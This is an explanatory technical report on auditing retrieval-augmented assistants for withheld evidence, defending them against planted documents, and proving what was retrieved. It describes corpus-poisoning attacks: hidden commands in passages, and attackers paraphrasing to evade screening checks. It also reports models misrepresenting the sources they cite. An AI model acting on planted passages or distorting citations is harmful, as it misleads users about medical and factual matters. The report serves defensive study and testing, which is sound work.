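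That many questions can also exceed a service's limit. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) limited its tests to 150 questions in three hours and paused them for two hours whenever a chatbot reported too many questions. It also warns that a platform's terms may forbid automated testing, even for research. If the chatbot's filter is a classifier, bisection may find nothing meaningful however many questions the auditor asks.

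### Paired questions

Paired questions are the most practical substitute for truisms, and they need no special access. The auditor writes two questions that should draw on the same source and differ only in the suspected trigger. For the Tarvelin example, the first could be "What are the regulator's rules for storing medicines at home? I don't take Tarvelin." The second would name another drug. Neither name is relevant to the answer, so the regulator's page should appear about equally often for both questions.

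The auditor asks each of the two questions 20 times, each time in a new chat, and alternates between them so that any change to the system affects both. Suppose the page appears in 12 of the 20 runs that name the other drug and 4 of the 20 that name Tarvelin. If the name made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about 1.1% of the time.

That result would show that the name affects retrieval, but not that anyone intended it. The name changes the question's embedding, and a model that searches for Tarvelin may fill its results with pages about the drug. Repeating the test with several other drug names shows whether Tarvelin's effect is unusual. The test would not detect a fixed block-list, which keeps the page out of both sets of answers.

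### Comparison with a reference system

To look for a fixed filter, an auditor can ask a second system the same questions. Suppose other assistants cite the hospital registry in 20% of their answers about drug side effects, and the assistant under test doesn't cite it in any of 14 answers. If it had the same chance of citing the registry, the probability of 14 misses would be:

(1 − 0.20)¹⁴ = 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044

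This probability is low enough to deserve attention, but the calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Fourteen runs of one question aren't independent, because whatever kept the registry out of the first run probably affects the rest, so the auditor should ask 14 different questions. The number of sources checked also matters. If the auditor checks 100 sources that each had a 20% chance of appearing in any one answer, about four would be absent from all 14 by luck.

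The test needs far more answers when a source is cited less often. If the other assistants cite the registry in only 5% of their answers, the assistant being tested would have to leave it out of 59 answers in a row for the result to be about as surprising.

Even a thousand misses would not establish that the operator removed the registry, because the assistant's search index may never have included it. The misses are equally likely under a block-list and an incomplete index, so by Bayes' rule they do not change the odds between the two.

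Differences between providers are large enough to make this a concern. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the citations of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The provider accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, and models from the same provider cited similar kinds of sources. Five providers are a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the search service had more influence than the model over which sources appear.

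The best comparison is the same product with one thing changed, such as the user's country. Citizen Lab used Bing's Canadian results to estimate how many pages were affected by the censorship rules it was studying, because it knew of no Chinese political censorship of Bing's results in Canada. If a source appears for Canadian users but never for Chinese ones, it is probably in the company's index, although local ranking could still explain the difference.

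### Canary documents

An auditor who can publish pages can directly test whether a system takes them in. The auditor publishes a canary document, a harmless and unique page such as one giving the date of an invented village festival, waits for crawlers to find it, and then asks the system about the festival. Nobody else has written about the festival, so no other page on it competes with the canary for retrieval, and an answer with the right date shows that the page entered the corpus.

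If the system's answers show no knowledge of the festival, a filter may have rejected the page, but the crawler may also never have visited it, or visited too recently for the page to be in the index. To separate these explanations, the auditor can publish pairs of canary pages that differ only in what might trigger the filter. To test for a filter against bad reviews, one page could report that an invented kettle leaks and the other that a different invented kettle works well.

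Suppose the auditor publishes ten such pairs, and the system finds eight of the good reviews but only one of the bad ones. If the system treated both kinds alike, it would favor the good reviews this strongly only about 0.3% of the time. Because the pages have the same host, length and date, an incomplete index is not a good explanation for the difference. The subject of the reviews should be harmless. An invented side effect of a real drug would be a poor choice because the system might repeat it to a patient.

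To test whether the operator has blocked a regulator's website, the regulator would have to put a canary on that site, because a canary on the auditor's own site can't reveal a block on another. If the system failed to retrieve the canary, that would point to a block on the domain or a problem with crawling it.

A canary also shows only what happens when someone asks about it. *Rent-a-RAG* (Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues, 2026) left canaries out of its comparison of auditing methods partly because ordinary questions may never bring one up. An auditor who finds the kettle page by asking about the kettle by name hasn't shown that the system would find it for someone asking which kettle to buy.

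### Watermarked corpora

A publisher with many documents can watermark all of them instead of adding new ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. Researchers developed these methods to catch operators who use documents without permission, so they are designed to prove that a document is present.

Goultiaev Tolstokorov and colleagues had a language model reword each sentence several times. They kept versions that preserved the meaning and whose embeddings pointed slightly towards a secret direction, which only the publisher and its auditor know. When a RAG system paraphrases the document, some of that lean survives. The auditor divides the system's answers into short stretches, matches them to the publisher's documents and scores each one:

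s = u · v

Here u is the stretch's embedding and v is the secret direction, both of length 1. Without a watermark, the scores average about 0 and have a variance of about 1/d, where d is the number of values in the embedding. For d = 768, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a score of 0.02 for one stretch is unremarkable. But the average score of 100 independent stretches has a standard deviation of 0.0036, so an average of 0.02 would be more than five standard deviations above zero.

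In the researchers' main test, which mixed documents from several publishers in one system, the method detected reuse in every audit within 23 answers. It needed only the system's answers to questions, plus the publisher's original documents and key.

To test for withheld evidence, a hospital would use the method in reverse and look for answers that should contain its watermark but don't. A missing watermark is weak evidence of withholding unless the same questions produce the watermark in another system known to use the hospital's pages. Without that comparison, the watermark may be missing because the questions didn't call for those pages.

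A positive result doesn't show that the system has the whole collection either. *Ward* (2024), an earlier watermark test for whether a dataset is in a RAG corpus, reported perfect accuracy in its own experiments. But according to a later survey, *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), Ward's detector starts giving false positives when only 20% of the marked documents are in the corpus. An operator could remove four-fifths of a hospital's reports, including every warning, and still appear to use the hospital as a source. Watermarking by rewording documents is also a problem for some publishers, since a regulator, for example, can't let software paraphrase its legal advice.

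### Turning retrieval on and off

Some services let the user switch search off, which shows what the model answers from training alone. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SMA*, used this switch to work out whether a piece of information came from training, from retrieved documents or from neither. They also replaced, masked or slightly misspelled important words in the question many times, and estimated from the changes in the output how much each word mattered. They reason that a retriever can still find the right document after a small change to the question, while an answer from memory is more easily altered, so an answer that stays the same is more likely to come from retrieval.

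The switch can also help detect withheld evidence about older subjects. Suppose the assistant reports the hospital's 3% rate of liver injury in 15 of 20 answers with search off, but in only 2 of 20 with search on. The model evidently learned the finding in training, so the finding was once public, and something about the search step now keeps it out of most answers. The cause could be a filter, newer research that has replaced the figure, or an instruction to use only retrieved documents. The test doesn't work for a drug that came out after the model was trained, because the training data couldn't have included findings about its use.

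Not every service lets an auditor turn search off, and Sun, Liang and colleagues note that Grok did not. Telling a chatbot not to search is a weaker substitute, because the auditor can't be sure that it didn't search anyway.

### An operator's search for gaps

Operators can look into the corpus itself, but they rarely know which of its millions of passages are relevant to a question. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, developed a way to look for missing topics without labelling the whole corpus. Their method runs on top of an existing RAG system:

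1. The system answers the question as usual.
2. A language model lists the topics that the answer and its retrieved passages cover, along with the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
3. It writes five new questions about relevant topics that the list lacks. Each must contain one of those names, numbers or dates word for word, so that the search doesn't drift.
4. The system's own retriever searches for each new question.
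5. Another model call judges whether each new passage adds a topic, repeats one or is irrelevant.
6. The process repeats until it finds nothing new or reaches a limit, which was three rounds in the main tests.

When asked about alcohol and Tarvelin, the model might at first give only the manufacturer's advice for healthy adults. A new question that also mentions existing liver disease could then bring up the hospital's warning, which had ranked sixth for the original question.

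On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several documents, the method found 90.1% of the relevant documents after looking at an average of 238 passages. The top 500 passages for the original question contained 77.2%. On TREC-COVID, where hundreds of documents are relevant to each question, the method found 22.1%, slightly fewer than the 24.1% in the top 500 results of a keyword search. But 21.2% of the relevant documents it found were outside the top 500 of keyword search, embedding search and a combination of both, so asking different questions reached documents that a longer list of results did not.

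Three people judged 123 of the documents that all three searches had missed, and by majority vote they found that 78.9% added information to the original answer. This result is encouraging, but the standard is not demanding, because the system had written the original answer from only ten passages. A document can also add information without changing the conclusion.

Each audited question takes 250 to 500 calls to a language model, so Joshi and colleagues recommend the method for periodic samples, for instance before an operator installs a new embedding model. The method uses the system's own retriever and corpus, so it can find passages that ranking pushed down but not documents that never entered the corpus. An operator can extend it to filters by running it with the filter on and then off. The filter removes the topics that turn up only when it is off.

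### Why reading the answer is a weak test

Reading an assistant's answer is not a good way to find withheld evidence, because a well-written answer based on passages C, D and E contains no sign that A and B exist. Most people judge assistants this way, and many operators now have another language model do the reading. Experiments show that models often miss omissions even when they have the complete original to compare with.

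*AbsenceBench* gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The F1 score combines the share of missing items that a model named with the share of its answers that were correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, with 87.3% on poems, 95.4% on numbers and only 30.9% on code.

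Models found added text much more easily than missing text. Three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code when they had to find inserted lines, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions. The researchers suspect that this comes from attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single absent source may be especially hard to detect.

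The project leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place in June 2026, so it doesn't show how well today's best models perform. Those models may be much better at comparing two texts line by line, but an outside auditor doesn't have the original text.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues came closer to real auditing by testing models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct version and one flawed version. In 298 pairs the flawed note left out a fact, and in the rest it added or altered one. Across eight judge designs, the rate at which a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where guessing gives 0.50.

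Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. People may have less trouble with omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught them about as often as other errors.

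*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same weakness in models that review lists of acceptable answers. When two entries were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, but they proposed about 1.1 unnecessary additions to each complete list. More capable models were more willing to add entries but no better at finding the missing ones. If an auditor asks a model whether an answer leaves anything out, the model will probably suggest something even if the answer is complete, so the suggestion is weak evidence of a gap.

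An auditor can still use the method from the medical study. Before reading the answer about Tarvelin, the auditor lists what a complete one should cover, such as trial results, reports from hospitals, the regulator's advice and the risk for people with liver disease, and then checks the answer for each item. The list has to come from someone who knows the subject or from a separate search, because the assistant's own sources may be incomplete. A missing item shows only that the answer has a gap, so the auditor then has to use one of the other tests to find out why.

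Checking citations is worthwhile for a different reason, which is that models often misrepresent their sources or cite unsuitable ones. Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models and compared 761,495 citations in the answers with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence containing the citation distorted or invented what the page said, and 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 cited few unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misrepresented what its sources said (42.3%), while Claude Haiku cited more unsuitable sources (30.1%) but misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%).

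The researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited pages. A small model, GPT-4o mini, made the judgements, though it agreed well with human checkers on samples. The larger limitation for detecting withheld evidence is that a citation audit starts from the sources an answer cites, so it can't reveal missing ones.

### Choosing a test

| Test | Access needed | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
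|---|---|---|---|
| Truism query | A search engine with operators such as "site:" | That a filter reacts to particular words, and often which ones | Whether documents were missing before the search |
| Paired questions | Ordinary use of the chatbot | That a word in the question changes which sources appear | Whether filtering or ranking caused the change; any fixed filter |
| Reference system | Ordinary use of two systems | That a source appears less often than elsewhere | Whether a filter, a different index or ranking is responsible |
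| Canary documents | The ability to publish pages | That a page entered the corpus; with matched pairs, that content affects intake | Whether the operator has blocked someone else's website |
| Watermarked corpus | Control over a publisher's documents | That answers draw on the publisher's text | That the system has the whole collection, or why a watermark is absent |
| Retrieval on and off | A working switch | That searching removes something the model learned in training | Why it disappears; anything newer than the training data |
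| Re:CAP | The operator's retriever and corpus | That relevant passages in the corpus did not reach the model | What never entered the corpus |
| Checklist for the answer | The answer and knowledge of the subject | That an expected topic is missing | Whether the retriever or the model left it out |
| Citation audit | The answer and the cited pages | That the answer misrepresents a source or uses an unsuitable one | What the answer should have cited but didn't |

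## Limiting the damage from bad documents

An operator can defend against planted documents by controlling who adds to the corpus, screening the passages the retriever returns, giving more weight to reliable sources, and combining passages so that a few bad ones can't change the answer. If an answer is still wrong, the operator can trace the error to a document.

### Controlling who can add documents

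Upload controls reduce the chance that a planted document enters the corpus. In a company system, the operator can require a named account for every upload, hold documents from suppliers and customers until an employee approves them, and record who contributed each passage. Waiting for approval also delays honest contributions, including urgent corrections to a safety manual. On the open web, the operator can only choose which sites to admit.

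The record of contributors also helps the later defences, most of which work only while bad passages are a minority. If the system allows at most one passage per contributor, someone who steals two accounts can add at most two passages to the evidence set. On the web, domains are a poor substitute for contributor records, because one person can register many domains and a single page of comments has many authors.

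### Screening retrieved passages

Bin Munir and colleagues put three checks between the retriever and the model. The first re-embeds the 50 retrieved passages with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest. The second discards any passage whose opening words nearly repeat the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. In the third, a language model answers the question without the passages, then discards those that clearly contradict its answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update. In uncertain cases, it keeps the passage.

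The tests used GPT-3.5 with five planted passages per question. The default setting, which runs the third check only when the first two disagree, cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on the Google questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Its accuracy under attack was 74%, 58% and 76%, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% for an undefended system that was not under attack. All the defended figures come from tests with planted passages, so they don't measure how screening affects accuracy when there is no attack.

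Most of the protection came from the second check, which alone cut the success rate on the Google questions to 4%. An attacker who knows about this check can paraphrase the question instead of repeating it. Paraphrased texts still reached the top 50 almost every time. Against the first two checks, they succeeded on 32% of the Google questions. Running the third check on every passage lowered that rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knows which second embedding model the system uses.

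*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) searches for fresh evidence instead of relying on the first results. It drops passages that share too few or suspiciously many keywords with the question, then produces a candidate answer from each remaining passage separately. For each candidate, it writes a new query and searches again, excluding the passages it has already used. The model then removes unsupported claims from the new passages, generates a passage about the subject from its own knowledge, and answers from both.

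The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B when it receives five passages. For the attacked columns, the researchers planted five passages per question, using a mix of three attack methods.

| Question set | No documents | Ordinary RAG, no attack | ShieldRAG, no attack | Ordinary RAG, attacked | ShieldRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 81% | 79% | 87% | 30% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 56% | 55% | 63% | 10% | 57% |
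| MS-MARCO | 82% | 89% | 90% | 36% | 80% |

With ShieldRAG, the attack success rate fell from 64–88% to 5–14%. But under attack, ShieldRAG did about as well as the same model with no documents, so some of the protection may come from the model already knowing the answers. Accuracy on the attacked Google questions fell from 77% to 68% when the researchers left out the model's written recollections, which a model would not have about a drug that came out after its training.

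ShieldRAG takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as ordinary RAG. When there was no attack, it usually kept or improved accuracy, but with a different model and retriever, accuracy on the Google questions fell from 79% to 70%. The researchers tested an attacker who knew the keyword thresholds and could rewrite the planted passages up to ten times per question. On HotpotQA, this raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 27%. They did not test an attacker who plants extra passages for the second search to find.

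### Weighting sources by reliability

Screening judges passages one question at a time, but an operator can also keep a record of how reliable each source has been. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate this without human fact-checkers. They ask every source the same set of checking questions, answering each time only from that source's documents. All N sources start with equal votes, and the answer with the most votes counts as correct. Each source then gets a new weight:

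reliability = answers that match the winning answer / answers given

weight = N × reliability − 1

The method repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights converge. To answer a user's question, it takes a weighted vote among the few most reliable sources that have relevant information.

Suppose five sites cover the drug Tarvelin. The hospital registry has a reliability of 0.9 and the regulator 0.8, which gives them weights of 3.5 and 3. Three online sellers each have a reliability of 0.4, which gives them a weight of 1 each. If the sellers call the drug safe and the other two sites report harm, the sellers win an equal vote by 3 to 2, but the registry and regulator win a weighted vote by 6.5 to 3.

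The same formula can reward sources for copying each other. Suppose the sellers all use the same text and so agree on all ten checking questions, while the registry and the regulator contradict them on six. The sellers win every vote, so each gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4. The registry and the regulator each get a reliability of 0.4 and a weight of 1. Repeating the vote with these weights doesn't change the result, because the sellers win the six disputed questions by 12 to 2.

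Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated sources, including a test in which each source was right either 10% or 90% of the time. They report that the method consistently beat ordinary RAG and equal voting. But Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, point out that nobody had shown that it could withstand deliberate attacks. For example, a site could answer the checking questions honestly and lie only about its own product.

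### Voting with a guarantee

A stronger defence comes with a certificate, a proof that a limited number of bad passages cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The model reads each passage separately, and each reading produces one vote on the answer, so a bad passage can affect only one vote.

Suppose the model reads ten passages about Tarvelin and the liver. Seven lead it to answer "yes", two lead it to answer "no", and one doesn't address the question, so "yes" leads by a margin of 5. An attacker does the most damage by replacing a "yes" passage with one that leads the model to answer "no", which removes one "yes" vote and adds one "no" vote. Each replacement therefore lowers the margin by at most 2, and m replacements lower it by at most 2m.

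| Passages replaced | Worst-case vote | Margin | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | −1 | No |

Three replacements won't necessarily change the answer, since they might hit passages that already said "no", but there is no guarantee.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach as RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. Their main certificate covers an attacker who adds passages instead of choosing which ones to replace. Adding m passages pushes out the m lowest-ranked ones, so the answer is safe if its lead among the remaining passages is greater than m. If the two "no" passages and the undecided one rank last, the answer is safe against four added passages, because six "yes" votes would remain and the attacker would have four. If "yes" passages rank last, the answer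 is safe against only two added passages.

Counting votes is harder when answers are free text, because "It can" and "Yes, in 3% of patients" are the same vote in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops those below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from only the remaining keywords. A planted passage can raise a word's count by only 1, however often it repeats the word.

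With a threshold of 2 and one planted passage, keywords in two or more honest answers always stay. Keywords in no honest answer never get in, because the planted passage can raise their count only to 1. The attacker controls only the keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer. To certify a question, the researchers try every combination of these keywords and check that the model's final answer is correct each time. If there are more than 15 of them, they skip the check and count the question as uncertified.

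The RobustRAG experiments used ten Google search results per question, one of them bad. On questions about recent news, Mistral 7B with RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG, and 38% of its answers were certified. On the Google questions, RobustRAG was right 61% of the time and 26% of its answers were certified. A certified answer always contains the correct one, even if the attacker knows the whole system, though it could also mention the false one. In tests with real attacks, the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time.

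Reducing answers to keywords lowers the quality of longer texts. Mistral's score for writing biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, although a second version of RobustRAG, which combines the model's predictions token by token, reached 71.2. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also offers no protection once most of the retrieved passages are bad. When Wei and colleagues tested it with five passages per question, attacks on the Google questions succeeded 15% of the time with one planted passage and 58% of the time with five.

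Shen and colleagues avoid the loss of detail by using the votes only to choose passages. Their system answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the main model those passages in full. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked passages.

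The defense barely reduced accuracy in the absence of an attack. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 66.0% on the Google questions, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG, and 80.1 out of 100 on biographies, compared with 81. When the top-ranked of ten passages contained a hidden command, the model scored 59.6% on the Google questions with the defense and 31.2% with ordinary RAG.

The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it depends on how often the contradiction checker makes mistakes. The proof allows at most a fifth of the passages to be bad. With ten passages, two of them bad, the checker must report false contradictions between honest passages in fewer than one in 16 pairs. With 50 passages, ten of them bad, the limit is one in 80. The proof also applies only when there are enough passages, and it gives no specific probability for ten passages.

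For larger sets, the system draws 20 random samples of two passages each, with each passage 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. The last of 50 passages has about a 2% chance of appearing in at least one sample. This helps explain why an attack on the 50th passage left accuracy on the recent-news questions unchanged for all three models. But an accurate warning in 50th place would be just as unlikely to reach the model.

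All these certificates rest on assumptions that an operator has to check:

- The number of bad passages stays within the limit. The votes can't confirm this, so it depends on upload controls and the retriever.
- A single passage is enough to answer the question. Reading passages separately works badly when the answer combines facts from several.
- The model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same passage. Xiang and colleagues arranged this by always taking the most probable next token, but many chatbots choose partly at random.
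- The honest passages point to the right answer. If most of them are wrong, the certificate protects the wrong answer.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some planted documents will get past these defenses, and the operator then has to find them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced this task. In its example, a user presses a feedback button to report a wrong answer, and a tracing system looks for the texts that caused it. The paper's method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to label each retrieved passage as poisoned or harmless. It removes the poisoned passages and retrieves again, repeating until it finds no more.

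*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to the exact words responsible. The system logs the complete prompt and answer for each question. When a wrong answer is reported, it reruns the prompt with one passage blanked out at a time to find the passage most responsible. It then blanks sentences and phrases in that passage, and keeps shortening the phrase as long as blanking it still removes the wrong answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

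Cui and Liu tested this on five attacks and six models. They measured the overlap between the marked words and the planted ones, where 100% is an exact match. The average overlap was 84% to 97% on the Google questions, depending on the attack, and 67% to 94% on MS-MARCO. Earlier methods, which they adapted to mark words instead of whole passages, reached 26% to 81% on the Google questions.

These scores cover only answers that matched a planted claim. On MS-MARCO, the four open models gave answers that matched no planted claim in 27% to 48% of runs. GPT-5 mini declined to answer at least 88% of the time, so it gave few wrong answers to trace.

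*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for detecting an attack before the model answers. TRACE measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards giving an answer, which requires access to the model's internals. It raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and identified at least part of the attacker's target answer in 81%.

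TRACE also raised false alarms on 13% of harmless evidence sets. The rate was 39% on 17 sets in which at least three honest passages supported the right answer. Agreement alone doesn't show whether passages are truthful or part of an attack, so errors are possible both with voting, which treats agreement as a sign of truth, and with TRACE, which treats it as a sign of attack.

Once the operator has found a planted passage, they can check the upload records for other documents from the same account and the logs for earlier answers that used the passage. Tracing can't identify a missing document as the cause of a wrong answer, though. If a filter removed the regulator's warning and the model then called Tarvelin safe, blanking the manufacturer's leaflet might change the answer, and tracing would then attribute the error to the leaflet even though it is accurate.

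### Defences as source filters

The main objection to these defences is that they can distort the evidence just as a block-list can, because they also exclude some documents or reduce their influence.

The tests by Bin Munir and colleagues show how many genuine passages a defence can remove. In the paraphrasing attack on the Google questions, the first check discarded an average of 17 of the 50 passages per question, of which only about 2.5 were planted and more than 14 were genuine. The third check could discard a regulator's first warning about a drug if the model's training data had described the drug as safe. On ten questions about events after the model's training, this check dropped none of the 50 genuine passages. But the training data contained nothing about those events for the passages to contradict, so questions whose answers had changed since training would be a harder test.

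Choosing the largest consistent set can also remove one side of a real dispute. Suppose the system retrieves four accurate documents about Tarvelin. The hospital registry and the regulator's warning lead the model to answer that the drug can harm the liver, while the manufacturer's leaflet and press release lead it to answer that the drug doesn't. The two sets are the same size, so Shen and colleagues' system keeps the higher-ranked warnings and drops the manufacturer's documents. If the system retrieves one more accurate press release from the manufacturer, the manufacturer's set becomes the largest and the system drops both warnings instead.

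Agreement among passages is no protection when someone has already removed the ones that disagree. Suppose seven of ten passages say that Tarvelin is safe, two report harm and one doesn't address the question. The answer "safe" is certified against two replacements. The operator then blocks the two sources that report harm, and the next two passages in the ranking, which say that the drug is safe, take their place. The vote is now 9 to 0, so the answer is certified against four replacements, even though blocking those sources has made the evidence worse.

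Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose treating exclusion as one of four options. A system can also pass a page on unchanged, pass it on with a note about the source's interests, or send it to a person for review. Reviewers rate each page from 0 to 1 on the source's stake in the answer (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how poorly it discloses its stake (O) and how independent it appears (P):

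risk score = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

A review site that earns hidden commissions might get ratings of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, for a score of 0.87. A press release that fully discloses its origin gets 0 for O and therefore 0 overall. The score is meant to detect hidden interests, so it would not stop a manufacturer from filling the results with openly labelled pages.

In a pilot with 200 web pages, excluding every page that scored 0.5 or higher kept 62% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages given more weight. A stricter threshold of 0.4 kept 46%. Only one reviewer rated each page, so the pilot doesn't show whether two reviewers would agree. Zhou, Qian and colleagues warn that the remaining pages may overrepresent one publisher or lack evidence found only on an excluded page.

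Zhou, Qian and colleagues propose a matched test of whether filtering improves answers. The operator saves one set of retrieved pages and has the same model answer from all of them, from a filtered set, and from a set with notes about each source's interests. People then judge the answers without knowing which set each came from. The operator must not search again after filtering, because new pages could change the answer for unrelated reasons. The researchers have not run this test, so it is unclear whether adding notes works better than excluding pages.

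Labelling doubtful passages instead of removing them preserves evidence, but a label may not be enough. In the 72 attacks described earlier, only an explicit instruction not to let the claim decide the selection worked well, so an operator should tell the model how to use the label. Some material, such as a fake helpline number, is too dangerous to keep even with a label.

Another defense is to keep the passages diverse, for example by limiting each publisher to one passage or reserving a place for a passage that disagrees with the majority. A limit per publisher would stop the manufacturer's extra press release from tipping the majority against the warnings, unless the manufacturer published it under another name. A reserved place could preserve a lone warning, but an attacker could easily exploit it by planting a passage that disagrees with the rest.

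An operator that logs the passages its defence discards can check the defence by putting them back for a sample of questions and asking again. If an answer changes, someone should read the restored passages to see whether the defence stopped an attack or removed a valid objection. A log that starts with the retrieved passages will miss anything a block-list removed before the search, so the operator also needs to repeat the test with the block-list switched off.

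## Proving what was retrieved

An operator's logs only convince people who trust the operator. A hospital that buys a drug-information assistant, or a regulator that suspects one of hiding warnings, needs a provenance guarantee, a checkable assurance about where the retrieved passages came from and how the system chose them. A company could advertise "verified retrieval" after proving any one of six claims. For an answer about Tarvelin and the liver that draws on passages A, B and C, the claims are:

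- Origin: passage A is what the hospital published.
- Membership: passage A belongs to a fixed corpus.
- Ranking: A, B and C are the correct top three for this question in that corpus.
- Delivery: the model received A, B and C.
- Use: the answer depended on them.
- Completeness: the corpus left out nothing it should contain.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A genuine hospital page can be in the corpus without ever reaching the model, for example.

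| Claim | Tool | What the reader must trust | Cost | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Publisher's signature | The publisher's key | Little computing, but publishers must manage keys | Routine for software, rare for articles |
| Membership | Hash commitment | That everyone sees the same published value | 640 bytes per proof for a corpus of a million | Mature method, seldom applied to RAG |
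| Ranking | Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the committed index | Seconds to minutes per question | Research prototypes |
| Delivery | Hardware that attests to its software | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | Up to about 7% in speed | Sold by large cloud providers |
| Use | Reruns with a passage removed or changed | That the tested model is the one in service | At least one more answer per passage | Available to any operator |
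| Completeness | Public logs checked against outside lists | Whoever compiles the lists | Staff to maintain and check the lists | Established for website certificates, not for search |

### Signing passages at the source

A signature starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. To sign a page, the hospital combines the page's hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can then use the hospital's public key to check that the page is unchanged. The reader has to trust that the hospital kept its private key secret and that the public key belongs to the hospital.

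Someone who has only one passage from a page can't check a signature on the whole page. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) solves this problem for audio recordings. The publisher splits a recording into chunks, hashes each one, combines the hashes into a single value and signs that value, so anyone can check one chunk without the rest of the recording. A hospital could do the same with the passages of a report.

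Exact hashing can reject a genuine passage, though, because the hash changes if a text extractor alters the spacing or drops a footnote. MerkleSpeech avoids this by hashing a fingerprint of the sound instead of the file itself. Loose matching is riskier for text, where 3% and 0.3% differ by only two characters, so publishers and operators would do better to agree on one way of converting files to text.

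Signatures stop someone from passing off a planted page as the hospital's, but a valid signature doesn't make a passage true. The manufacturer can sign a misleading leaflet, and an outsider can sign planted pages in their own name. An old leaflet still passes after the manufacturer has corrected it, unless the signature covers a date and the system checks for a newer version.

### Fixing a corpus with a Merkle tree

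To prove membership, the operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the whole corpus. Hashing all the documents together would give such a value, but anyone who wanted to check one document would then need all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose a corpus has eight documents, and someone wants to check document 3:

1. The operator hashes each document, which gives h1 to h8.
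2. It hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. It does the same with those to get h1234 and h5678, and once more to get a single value, the root.
3. It publishes the root.
4. To prove that document 3 is in the corpus, it supplies h4, h12 and h5678.
5. The checker hashes document 3 to get h3, then combines it with h4 to get h34, with h12 to get h1234, and with h5678 to get a root. If this matches the published root, document 3 is in the corpus.

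The proof for eight documents takes three hashes because 2³ = 8. In general, a proof for n documents takes log₂(n) hashes, as *TreePIR* (2022) explains. For a corpus of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) documents, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the corpus adds one hash to the proof.

*TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Answers, a protocol that attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved passage. The system makes a claim only if all the passages supporting it pass both checks, which are light enough to run on every answer.

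The operator has to publish the root before anyone asks a question. Otherwise it could wait for a complaint and then build a tree that suits its defence. Even a root published early doesn't show what the operator left out, because a tree built without the hospital's report has a root that looks just as valid.

### Why a search is hard to prove

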